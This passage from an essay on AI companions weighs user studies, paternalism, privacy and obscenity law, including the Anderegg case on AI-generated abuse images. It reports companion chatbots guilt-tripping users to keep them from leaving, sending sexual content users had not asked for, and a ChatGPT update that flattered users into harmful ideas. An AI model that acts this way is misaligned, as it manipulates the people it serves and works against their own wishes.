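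Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated romance from other uses in *Frictionless Love*. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions with companions, label the companion's role in each, and infer benefits, harms and signs of addiction. The companion was a friend in 36% of the interactions and a romantic partner in 31%. Benefits (11,245) slightly outnumbered harms (10,852). When the companion was a romantic partner, the most common sign of addiction was using the chatbot to manage one's mood (38%), and 15% of these interactions showed strong attachment. Disruption to daily life was more typical of companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%).

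These labels deserve some scepticism. In one of the paper's examples, someone sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and "completely distracted at work". The researchers counted this post as a benefit, a harm and two signs of addiction, but it could just as well describe a new boyfriend. Self-selection is a bigger problem. People who post about their companions are probably more attached to them, or more upset, than people who don't, and the researchers took only the more popular posts from the largest community. The percentages therefore don't measure how common any effect is among users, and without a comparison group they can't establish that romantic use causes it.

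None of the trials isolates romantic or sexual use. In the week-long loneliness study, the software removed explicit messages before they reached the model, and Kirk and colleagues had no romantic condition. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, only about a dozen of the 331 people still using chatbots described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner. Claims that erotic roleplay in particular harms or benefits the adults in case 1 are therefore guesses.

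### When Replika removed erotic roleplay

Restrictions can also hurt users. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic roleplay, which it had sold as part of a subscription. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, but the removal applied to adults everywhere. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), companions that used to join in sexual scenes replied "let's change the subject" after the change.

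*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Luka gave no notice before removing erotic roleplay from Replika. On a forum with 60,000 members, users called their companions "lobotomized" and said they were heartbroken, and some reported suicidal thoughts. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of people who lost companions during a change in Chinese regulation, summarises earlier research that documented grief and anger among Replika users. Some concluded that their companion was no longer the same entity, although it was still in the app. Luka restored erotic roleplay for existing customers the month after removing it.

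*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found in Reddit discussions that people who thought such a loss was reversible kept trying to repair the companion, while those who thought it was final were more likely to come to accept it. Some believed the companion was still intact and that the company was holding it back.

These accounts also come from people who chose to post, so nobody knows what share of Replika's users suffered badly. They describe reactions to the sudden withdrawal of erotic roleplay. If Luka had never offered it, nobody would have grieved for it, though some people would have missed out on something they valued. People also grieve for dogs and dead friends, so grief doesn't show that an attachment was bad for them, though a supporter of restriction might argue that it shows how strong a hold the product had.

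Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. Some said that safety features had stigmatised them, and some had received sexual content they hadn't asked for. The interviewees wanted neither prohibition nor deregulation.

### The unsafe bridge and the slavery contract

Even if spending several hours a day with a companion makes some people worse off, it doesn't follow that anyone may stop them. In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. This does not really infringe his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river.

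This is soft paternalism, because the official stops the man from doing something he would not choose if he knew the facts. If the man knew about the danger and wanted to cross anyway, perhaps for the thrill, stopping him would be hard paternalism. Mill thought that when there is only a risk of injury, the official may warn the man but not stop him. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". The last phrase describes someone who cannot think about what they are doing at that moment. Critics of companions could apply it to case 5, but a user who goes to work, buys groceries and returns to the companion every evening has plenty of time to reflect.

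Mill also held that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that society leaves people's voluntary choices alone for the sake of their freedom, and this choice would end that freedom. Feinberg reached much the same result without overriding a voluntary choice. He thought the state may refuse to recognise any irrevocable contract of this kind because the stakes are so high and tests of voluntariness are so fallible. Someone who spends an evening with an AI companion can still spend the next one differently. An app whose terms forbade users to cancel would be a closer parallel, and a court could refuse to enforce those terms without taking a view on companionship.

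### When a choice is voluntary enough

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg defined a fully voluntary choice as one made by a competent person who knows the relevant facts, whom nobody is coercing or manipulating, and whose judgement is not temporarily distorted by something like drink, panic or exhaustion. Hardly any real choice meets this standard, so he asked whether a choice is voluntary enough. The more likely, serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. He also held that the state may interfere briefly to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary.

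On the present evidence, the harm in case 5 is uncertain, usually moderate and mostly reversible, so an ordinary adult decision should be voluntary enough to be respected. If the user starts discussing suicide with the companion, the possible harm is grave and permanent. Interrupting the conversation to offer help would then be justified even if there was only some doubt about the user's state of mind.

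Loneliness alone doesn't make an adult's use of an AI companion involuntary. It gives people a reason to look for company, much as hunger gives them a reason to buy bread, and buying bread when hungry is still a choice. If loneliness invalidated choices, many decisions to marry would be invalid too. Severe depression can impair a particular person's competence, but a rule for all lonely adults would treat most of them as incompetent without cause. A ban would also take away one response to loneliness without supplying another.

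A company can exploit lonely people, for instance by raising the price once a user has become attached. This is an objection to the company's conduct, and it holds even if the user pays voluntarily.

### Companions that discourage leaving

Manipulation is a better reason to doubt that the user in case 5 is choosing freely. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. A language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, a hint at something the user would miss, or role-play of holding the user back. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used such pressure, so companies can evidently avoid it.

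The same researchers then tested whether the pressure works. After 15 minutes of chat, 1,161 adults said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. With the neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds, and with the other tactics, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

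An extra minute or so of conversation is far less than hours of use every day. But some people may have kept talking out of politeness, since 43% of those who continued answered politely and only 15% objected. The participants also had no history with the chatbot, and the same line might work better on someone who has confided in it for a year.

Repeated pressure matters most for users who want to cut down. Knox and colleagues compare serving a user's immediate wishes to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. The 17% of young adults in Muldoon and Mullally's survey who used a companion more than they would like seem to be in this position. Soft paternalism could help them by enforcing limits that they set after reflection, even against their later impulses, just as gamblers can ask a casino to turn them away. A cap on everyone's hours would also restrict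 people who are happy with how they spend their time.

A rule against manipulative farewells may not need paternalism at all. If a company uses guilt or deception to keep customers from leaving, the customers have not agreed to that treatment, and any resulting setback is harm in Feinberg's full sense. Mill's principle already allows the state to prevent it. However, some users want a clingy character. The researchers tested popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some of the pleading may have been part of the role. A sensible rule would allow such behaviour only when users ask for it, and would require a plain exit that works regardless of what the character says.

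### False beliefs about the companion

Suppose the user in case 5 stays up late because they believe the companion will sit alone in the dark after they log off. This belief is almost certainly false, whether or not machines can be conscious, because the model normally produces nothing for that user until the software runs it again. The user is in the same position as the man on the bridge, and telling them the truth respects what they want.

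Some users worry about their companion's welfare. Knox and colleagues describe a Replika user who had stopped talking to the companion for about a day, troubled by what would happen to it if the user could no longer visit. Design can encourage the beliefs behind such worries. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with the warm versions raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100, though most participants still thought it wasn't.

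Disclosure is the natural remedy, but it may change very little. Eom and colleagues found that users who recognised the risks kept using companions and tried to manage the risks themselves. Critics take this as evidence that information doesn't protect people. On Feinberg's account, it could equally show that ignorance was never the reason for the choice. If someone knows that a companion has no feelings and still enjoys its affection, the state has no false belief to correct. However, knowing a fact in general may not be enough to control one's feelings late at night. A company undermines its own disclosure if it states in the settings menu that the character is a program but lets the character say it will suffer if the user leaves. Soft paternalism supports requiring the company to stop the character from saying this.

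### A relationship that the company can rewrite

Users may also misjudge how secure the relationship is. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that a company can change how a companion behaves without having to answer for it within the relationship. You can ask a friend who turns cold why they changed, but a Replika user who asked this in February 2023 was talking to the altered character, which had not made the decision. Lange concludes that it is wrong for a company to keep this power while building a product that encourages users to expect what they would from a personal relationship, unless weightier reasons justify it.

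Lange argues that a company can have special obligations to users even if they know it runs the app and have accepted its terms. Lange's example is a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and reliance. This conduct creates obligations that the adviser still has even if the contract denies any special duty. Novelists also control characters whom readers love, but their case is different because a novel does not build trust through a continuing two-way exchange.

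The argument gives a good reason to think companies owe their users something. It doesn't show that the user's choice is involuntary, because people can knowingly enter relationships on insecure terms, as they do when they fall in love with someone on a short visa. Lange accordingly proposes that companies have a duty to notify users of updates that change a companion's personality, have those updates independently reviewed, and help users when a service closes. The argument does not apply to a companion that runs on the user's own computer if the user controls how it behaves.

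These duties could conflict with protecting users. One of Lange's examples is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT so flattering that it endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A compulsory notice period would have delayed the withdrawal, so the rule would need an exception for urgent safety changes. However, Luka could have claimed the same exception when it removed erotic roleplay.

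### Consent to injury: R v Brown

In some areas the law overrides consent even when nobody doubts that it was voluntary. The leading English case is *R v Brown*, which the House of Lords decided in 1993. A group of men had taken part in sadomasochistic sex in private. All had consented, nobody had complained, and none had needed medical treatment. By three votes to two, the judges upheld convictions for assault and wounding. They held that consent is no defence to causing actual bodily harm unless there is a good reason for the activity, which the law accepts for activities such as surgery, boxing and tattooing. In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights found that the convictions did not violate the men's right to private life.

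The majority's reasons were only partly paternalistic. Lord Templeman said that society must protect itself "against a cult of violence", which sounds more like moralism or a fear of harm to others. Lord Mustill, dissenting, thought that the case concerned private sexual relations and should not be dealt with under the law of violence. Three years later, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a husband who had branded his initials on his wife at her request, which it compared to tattooing. The line between good and bad reasons for injuring a consenting person has never been very clear, but Parliament confirmed in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 that consent to serious harm for sexual gratification is not a defence.

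*Brown* shows that English law sometimes overrides the consent of competent adults, but it gives little support to restricting AI companions, because it depends on bodily injury and roleplay in text causes none. English courts do count a recognised psychiatric illness as bodily harm, but not ordinary distress, and nobody has shown that companions usually cause such illness. If injury was the reason for the convictions in *Brown*, the same reason favours replacing the men's physical acts with roleplay in text.

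The philosopher Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism more directly in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people want to be healthy and solvent but make predictable mistakes in pursuing those goals, and that information often fails to help. She concludes that the state may force them to do better by their own standards, for example by banning cigarettes, if this does more good than harm. The usual objections are that officials make mistakes too, and that adults are entitled to run their own lives even when they do it badly. But a ban on companions would not currently meet even Conly's conditions. Smoking shortens lives, whereas the best trials of companions find small effects, some good and some bad, and the Replika episode shows that taking companions away can harm users.

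### Why minors are a separate question

Mill limited his harm principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". Protecting children therefore doesn't require the state to override a voluntary adult choice, or even to examine how each child decided. Children are still developing the capacities that make choices voluntary, and the state would protect very few of them if it waited for proof that each one was incompetent. Parents and legislators may restrict a 13-year-old's sexual roleplay with an AI companion for the child's own good, just as they restrict the child's drinking.

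This also limits what anyone can infer about adults from tragedies involving minors. In 2024 the mother of a Florida teenager who killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot sued the company, alleging that its design contributed to his death. The case is a strong reason to investigate how companions respond to suicidal users of any age, but it doesn't show that adults cannot consent to a romance with one. The trials described above enrolled only adults, so their small average effects don't show that companions are safe for children.

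A rule meant to protect children can also burden adults. Luka protected children from erotic roleplay by removing it for everyone. Age assurance burdens adults less, but it still has to be justified by the protection it gives children, because the adults have done nothing to suggest that their own choices are defective.

### Can soft paternalism justify anything?

Every choice involves some ignorance, pressure or passing mood. A critic of companions could therefore call any use of them involuntary and claim only to be protecting users' true wishes. The critic might argue that nobody would really choose a chatbot over a person, so anyone who does must be lonely, deceived or addicted. Feinberg's sliding scale seems to make this easier, because someone who exaggerates the danger can demand a degree of voluntariness that nobody could reach.

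To avoid this, soft paternalism needs independent evidence of the defect. The official in Mill's bridge example knows that the bridge is unsafe, and does not infer the man's ignorance from his crossing. A strange or dangerous choice can be a reason to check whether something is wrong, but once the check finds a competent and informed adult, the strangeness of the choice is no longer a reason to intervene. In case 5, the number of hours is only a reason to check, whereas a message designed to make the user feel guilty about leaving is evidence of manipulation.

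The remedy should also fit the defect in the user's consent. If the user is uninformed, the state can require disclosure. If the company manipulates the user, the state can forbid the manipulation, as some recent laws on companion design do. If the user is drunk or in despair, a pause may help. None of these problems justifies a permanent ban, because it would still bind users after the problem had gone.

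To be consistent, a legislator who thinks that spending six hours a day with an AI companion must be involuntary should say the same about six hours of video games or a hermit's life of prayer. There could be a relevant difference if a company has deliberately tuned its product to keep people from leaving. In that case, the legislator can regulate the tuning, in games as well as in companions.

These checks leave some hard cases. Addiction researchers disagree about how far compulsive habits impair choice, and a user who sincerely wants to stop on Monday may just as sincerely want to continue on Tuesday. Feinberg's theory does not settle which wish should count. The best available answer is probably to let users set limits on their own use in advance, with a delay, such as a day, before they can undo them.

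## Private use: the home, the company's server and the courts

Many adults would answer all these arguments by saying that what they do with a chatbot at home is private. "Private" can mean that nobody else is present, that the act affects nobody else, or that nobody else may look. In the five cases, private use means that the user is alone with the companion and shows the conversation to nobody, which guarantees only that nobody else is present. The user in case 4 can be alone and still wrong a former partner. The company behind an ordinary companion app has the transcript even when the user chats alone.

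If an act affects nobody else, the harm principle already protects it, and privacy adds little. Privacy matters more when an act may be harmful or wrong but the state could find out only by spying on people. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and critic of Mill, thought the law could punish vice but still wanted it to stay out of love and friendship. He compared regulating them to pulling an eyelash out of someone's eye with a pair of tongs.

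### Offence at what other people do alone

In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg limited the offence principle to serious, wrongfully caused offence, and to prohibitions that are necessary to prevent it and likely to work. He used an imagined bus ride to show that disgust and embarrassment can matter. Other passengers eat revolting things and have sex, and you would miss an appointment if you got off.

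Feinberg's principle requires legislators to weigh how intense and widespread the offence is, and how easily people can avoid it, against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it and whether they could do it somewhere else. This supports fining someone who plays a companion's sexual scene aloud on a bus, restricting explicit advertisements, and stopping companions from sending sexual messages that users haven't asked for. But when someone uses a companion at home, nobody else sees or hears it, and home is where the person on the bus could have played the scene instead.

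That leaves the distress of knowing that such things go on, which the neighbour who feels sick about case 2 can't escape by looking away. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that nobody who values liberty can accept a right to be free of such distress, because people would then be free to do only what nobody seriously minds. Feinberg took the feeling more seriously and called it "profound offence", but he noticed that people who feel it do not usually think of themselves as the victims. Someone outraged by case 3 thinks that sexual roleplay with a childlike character is wrong whether or not they hear about it. Their real argument is therefore legal moralism. The former partner in case 4 is an exception, because the companion is a copy of them and they can object on their own behalf.

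The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this kind of offence in *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981). Sex between men was then a crime in Northern Ireland, even at home. Police searching Jeffrey Dudgeon's house for drugs found personal papers and questioned him for hours about his sex life, though nobody prosecuted him. The court accepted that private homosexual acts might shock or offend many people there, but held that this alone could not justify punishing consenting adults. In *Norris v Ireland* (1988), it ruled against a similar Irish law because the law's existence interfered with David Norris's private life, even though the authorities had never used it against him. An unenforced ban on erotic roleplay would need justifying for the same reason.

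The European Court of Human Rights does not protect all conduct that takes place in private. When it upheld the convictions in *Brown*, it doubted that the conduct was entirely private, since many men had taken part and had shared videotapes. An adult alone with a chatbot has a stronger claim to privacy because nobody else takes part. Unlike the men in *Brown*, that adult has also injured nobody.

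### What Americans may keep at home

American courts have addressed more directly what people may read and watch alone. Most of the cases concern obscenity, which the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not cover. Under the test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

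In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police looking for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film in Robert Stanley's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene material. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Georgia claimed a right to protect people's minds from obscenity, but the court replied that the state had no business telling a man alone at home what to read or watch. Georgia also argued that obscenity leads to sexual violence. The court saw little evidence for this and said the state could no more ban possession on that ground than ban chemistry books because readers might make spirits. It rejected both the paternalist argument and the argument from remote harm, but only for possession at home. The court treated sale differently because the material might reach children or people who did not want to see it.

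Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, the court held that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to sell it, even to willing adults. Justice Hugo Black complained in a dissent the same day that *Stanley* might eventually protect only a man who writes salacious books in his attic, prints them in his basement and reads them in his living room.

Making sexual images of real children involves abusing them. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the court let states ban the sale of such images even if they are not obscene. The images are a permanent record of the abuse, and selling them gives people a reason to commit more of it. Osborne kept his photographs at home, as Stanley had kept his films, but in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the court let states ban possession there too, reasoning that Ohio was protecting the victims and trying to destroy the market rather than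 regulating Osborne's mind.

Congress then banned virtual child abuse material, meaning sexual depictions of children made without any real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it covered images that were neither obscene nor records of a crime. The government had argued that the material might encourage abuse, but the court held that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban, and found only a remote connection between the images and any child abuse.

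### Private sex and the sale of sex toys

*Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) extended the protection from what people watch to their sexual conduct. The Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex, and held that a state could not ban a practice only because the majority had traditionally considered it immoral. The court noted that the case involved no minors, coercion, injury, public conduct or prostitution. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in dissent that the reasoning would invalidate every law based only on morality, including obscenity laws.

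Federal appeals courts soon disagreed about whether Scalia was right. Alabama and Texas had both banned the sale of sex toys, which, like AI companions, companies sell openly and people mostly use alone. In *Williams v. Morgan* (2007), the Eleventh Circuit upheld Alabama's law. It held that public morality was still a legitimate reason for legislation, and distinguished *Lawrence* because selling is a public, commercial activity and Alabama did not punish anyone for using the devices. In *Reliable Consultants v. Earle* (2008), the Fifth Circuit struck down the Texas law. Texas said it wanted to discourage solitary sex and sex unrelated to procreation, but the court thought *Lawrence* ruled out that justification. It also held that a ban on sale burdens private use, because it makes the devices hard to get.

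The Fifth Circuit was surely right that a sales ban restricts private use. If Texas banned the sale of erotic companions but allowed people to use them, most of the adults in case 1 would lose them. But that doesn't mean every rule about selling needs the same justification as a ban on private use. A rule that vibrators must have safe batteries takes nothing away from their owners, and a rule against manipulative farewells leaves the user in case 1 with the same erotic scenes. The Supreme Court has never resolved the disagreement over sex toys, and in 2022 Justice Clarence Thomas urged it to reconsider *Lawrence*.

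### United States v. Anderegg

On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Stanley* to generative AI in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). According to the opinion, prosecutors say that Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and used it to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children. The Independent reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them abuse material. The government concedes that the charged images show no real child. It found Anderegg after Meta, which owns Instagram, reported messages in which he allegedly sent some of the images to a minor.

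Federal prosecutors charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, possessing them, and sending obscene material to a child under 16. The first three charges rest on a law Congress passed in 2003, after *Ashcroft*. The law covers only obscene depictions, but these can be drawings or computer images, and the child need not exist. The remaining charge rests on a general ban on sending obscene material to children. In 2025 a district judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others, and the government appealed.

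The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by pointing out that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded the software. The judges answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, according to the full opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material showing adults. The judges replied that the earlier ruling had depended on the films being in the home, not on what they showed.

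The government then gave four reasons why virtual images should be an exception:

1. Offenders may use them to groom children.
2. Using them may make sex with children seem normal, and so put real children at risk.
3. Banning them would help to shrink the market for images of real abuse.
4. Investigators increasingly cannot tell them from real photographs, so offenders who hold real images may escape conviction, and police may waste time searching for children who do not exist.

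All four concern harm to real children or the difficulty of catching the people who cause it. *Stanley* had made it hard to argue that the images were bad for Anderegg's own mind.

The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft*. On grooming, it held that the risk of material reaching children does not justify banning it for adults. It found the link between virtual images and abuse too remote. It called the market argument implausible, because few people would risk prison by abusing real children to make images if virtual ones were a perfect substitute. It also held that the state may not suppress lawful speech merely because it resembles unlawful speech. The appeals judges had misgivings about applying a 2002 ruling to today's image generators, but they upheld the dismissal because lower courts must follow Supreme Court precedent.

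*Ashcroft* had left room for the government to show a stronger and more direct connection to abuse, but according to the judges, prosecutors merely repeated their old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child abuse material had also engaged in aggravating conduct, before the offence or at the same time. But according to an earlier commission report, most research did not show that viewing the material, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences. As with violent pornography, men who are already dangerous may seek it out.

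The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it covers only possession, at home, of obscene images that show no real child. Anderegg still faces the charges for production, distribution and sending material to a child. He had claimed a right to make the images at home as well as keep them, but the appeal did not concern production. For now, he has a right to keep at home the pictures that the government is prosecuting him for making. Treating keeping and making differently is hard to defend if the reason for protecting possession is that he was alone and the images involved no real child.

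Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, added a concurrence that Judge Joshua Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for new guidance in a suitable case. Lee noted that two justices had predicted in 2002 that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that an image showed a real child. He also raised the possibility, which prosecutors had not, that demand for virtual images might increase demand for real ones to train on, because researchers have found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a statement by the child-protection group PACT, likewise stresses that such images draw on existing material.

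These are the best arguments for revisiting *Ashcroft*. According to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General, the national clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation received about 36.2 million in 2023. About 4,700 of them involved generative AI, and that number rose to 67,000 the next year. But both arguments are about pictures. An investigator would not mistake a text roleplay for a photograph of a missing child, and writing one does not require images of abuse.

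Anderegg's appeal does not seem to have advanced further by early December 2026. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) urged the Supreme Court in November to clarify the law. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) had already asked the justices in March to review Eddie Seaton's conviction under the same 2003 law for a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. Prosecutors had charged him with intending to distribute it, so his case does not depend on possession alone.

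### Canada's exception for private creations

Canada's Supreme Court gave more weight to possible harm in *R v Sharpe* (2001). John Robin Sharpe had challenged a ban on possessing child pornography, which in Canada can include drawings and written stories. The court required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", not scientific proof, as it had in *R v Butler* (1992), its leading case on pornography. It accepted that the material may make abuse seem normal, fuel some offenders' fantasies and help them groom children. The American court rejected much the same arguments a year later.

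The Canadian court nevertheless made an exception for writing and pictures that a person creates alone, keeps to themselves and intends only for personal use. It thought that punishing someone for a diary or a private drawing comes too close to punishing thought, and that such works pose little risk to children. It reasoned that if the exception covered only possession, people could lawfully own a drawing that was illegal to make. The exception therefore covers making the material too, so Canada avoided the odd result in *Anderegg*.

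In case 3, it is unclear whether the user alone created the roleplay. If the model is only a writing tool, the user is the sole author. But the model writes half the words and introduces events that the user did not plan. If a company stores the chat, it is even harder to say that the user alone keeps it. The exception therefore fits a program on the user's own computer much better than a commercial app, although the judges in 2001 were not considering either.

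### Words without pictures

American law treats words more leniently than images. The statute in *Anderegg* covers only visual depictions, so a text roleplay with a childlike character falls outside it. The category the Supreme Court created in *Ferber* is also limited to images. But words alone can be obscene. In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), the court allowed the prosecution of a bookseller over a novel with no pictures, though it acknowledged the special place of books in a free society.

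Federal law also forbids people to send or receive obscene material through an online service. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld convictions, some of them for emails that described the sexual abuse of children in words alone. *Stanley* did not protect Whorley, because he was charged with sending and receiving the material, not with possessing it at home. In principle, then, a user in case 3 could have a right to keep a saved conversation but no right to receive it from the company. The same could be true in case 2, or even case 1, if a jury found the text obscene.

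Prosecutions over text are rare, and the *Miller* test would be awkward to apply to a companion chat. The test applies to a work "taken as a whole", but it is not obvious what the whole is when a year of everyday conversation includes a couple of explicit evenings. Jurors would also have to apply their community's standards to a text that its author never meant the community to see.

### A chat on the company's server

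When somebody uses a companion app, the company's computers normally receive each message, generate the reply and store both. Employees and hackers may be able to read them. In 2024 a hacker stole data from Muah.AI, a companion site, including sexual prompts and about 1.9 million email addresses. Deleting a chat may not remove it from the company's computers. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the order lasted for months.

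American courts long followed a "third-party doctrine", under which people who hand information to a company lose their constitutional protection against a police search of it. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records held by Google. It held, by six votes to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of such records, so they will normally need a warrant. The court compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

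*Chatrie* concerned two hours of location data, and a conversation with a companion is usually more revealing than that. Prosecutors could reply that users choose to share information with the company's product, whereas a phone records its location automatically. This argument seems weak after *Chatrie*, because users want a reply from the program and do not want the company's staff, let alone the police, to read the conversation. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information generally.

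A warrant requirement limits the police but not the company. In *United States v. Blocker* (2026), Dropbox had told the national clearinghouse that a customer was storing child abuse material on its servers. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026) explains that Adam Blocker called this a government search because the Seventh Circuit had treated the clearinghouse as a government body. He lost, and Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) notes that appeals courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service amounts to consent to a search. Few users of an AI companion will have read the terms they accepted, and even fewer will have thought they were permitting a search of their sexual fantasies.

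The company's role weakens the user's claim to be left alone, but it also lets a state regulate companions without entering anyone's home. A state can enforce a ban on manipulative farewells by inspecting the product and testing it with invented users. It can also require age checks, which the Supreme Court upheld for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), though these make it easier to link a name to a chat. Rules about what adults may say are more intrusive because a company has to monitor private conversations to enforce them. A filter that blocks a scene and keeps no record intrudes much less than one that sends the transcript to an employee. So a legislator who wants companies to report simulated rape, as in case 2, would have to justify monitoring every user as well as restricting a few.

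### A model on the user's own computer

Some users download a model and run it at home. The conversation can then stay on their machine, where no company can read it, filter it or suddenly change the character's personality. Justice Black's example of a man who writes salacious books in his attic and reads them in his living room has become realistic, except that software now writes part of the text.

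Running the model locally makes it hard for anyone else to see the roleplay. Whether the roleplay affects anyone else depends on what the user does with it. In case 4, a local model spares the former partner one injury, because no company receives their letters. But the user still betrays a confidence by using the letters this way, and still has any sexual images. In case 5, a local model may lack the features that companies add to prolong use, but a lonely person can still talk to it all night.

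The state also loses its easiest means of enforcement, which is regulating companies. Those rules will still reach most people, since most use commercial services, but adults who want a forbidden scene can switch to a local model. To stop them, the state would have to restrict the distribution of general-purpose models, which have many other uses, or search people's computers. Police learned about Anderegg's laptop only because he allegedly sent images to a child, and prosecutors could have charged him for that without any law against private possession.

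For text roleplay in case 3, *Stanley* probably protects an American who keeps the conversation on their own computer. Federal obscenity law punishes people who make such text only if they intend to distribute it. To forbid this private use, a legislator would need much stronger evidence of harm to real children than is now available, or would have to argue that some acts are wrong enough to punish even when they harm nobody.

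## Legal moralism: may law forbid what harms no one?

Many countries punish people for having sex with a corpse, or with an adult brother or sister, and few voters want to repeal those laws. Harm to others doesn't easily explain them, because the dead person may have no living relatives to distress, and the siblings may both be willing and too old to have children. A legal moralist can explain them more simply by saying that the acts are wrong and the law may forbid them for that reason. On this view, someone who wants to ban the simulated rape in case 2 doesn't need to show that it harms anyone.

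### What legal moralists claim

In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg presents legal moralism as a rival to liberalism, which he defines as the view that preventing harm or offence to others is the only legitimate reason for a criminal prohibition. Hart asked whether the immorality of an act is *sufficient* to justify punishing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, this misdescribes legal moralists, who generally hold that immorality is a reason for punishment but that other reasons can outweigh it. Betraying a friend's secret is wrong, for instance, but a moralist can still think that prosecuting people for it would do more harm than good.

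Some philosophers also use "legal moralism" for a weaker claim, that the law may punish *only* what is wrong. Many liberals accept this claim, and Feinberg builds it into his definition of harm. The weaker claim would protect the user in case 1 if erotic roleplay is not wrong. The dispute is about the stronger claim, that an act's wrongness is a reason to forbid it even when it harms nobody.

Moralists disagree about which morality the law should enforce. Conventional morality is whatever the people in a society believe about right and wrong. Critical morality consists of principles that people can defend with good reasons and use to criticise those beliefs. Hart thought legal moralists had failed to distinguish the two. If most people in 1950s Britain were mistaken to condemn sex between men, a law enforcing their beliefs punished men who had done nothing wrong. But a legislator who wants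 to enforce the true morality has to know what it is, and may have to impose it on a public that disagrees.

### Stephen on sentencing

Stephen replied to Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He valued liberty for its results and rejected any simple principle about when the state may restrict it. He wanted to compare the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion in each case. He thought compulsion was bad if its aim was bad, if it would not work, or if its disadvantages were too great.

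In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, Stephen argued that the law already punishes vice. He imagined two men convicted of the same crime. One is ignorant and gave in to a strong temptation. The other is a man of rank and education who was hardly tempted but led the first man into the crime. If punishment served only to deter, the judge should be harsher to the ignorant man, because it takes a bigger threat to overcome a stronger temptation. In Stephen's parody, the judge hangs the ignorant man and releases the educated one with a warning. Real judges, if they distinguished between the two at all, would be harsher to the educated man. Stephen concluded that criminal law is partly "a persecution of the grosser forms of vice", which gives people's hatred of wickedness a regular and legal outlet.

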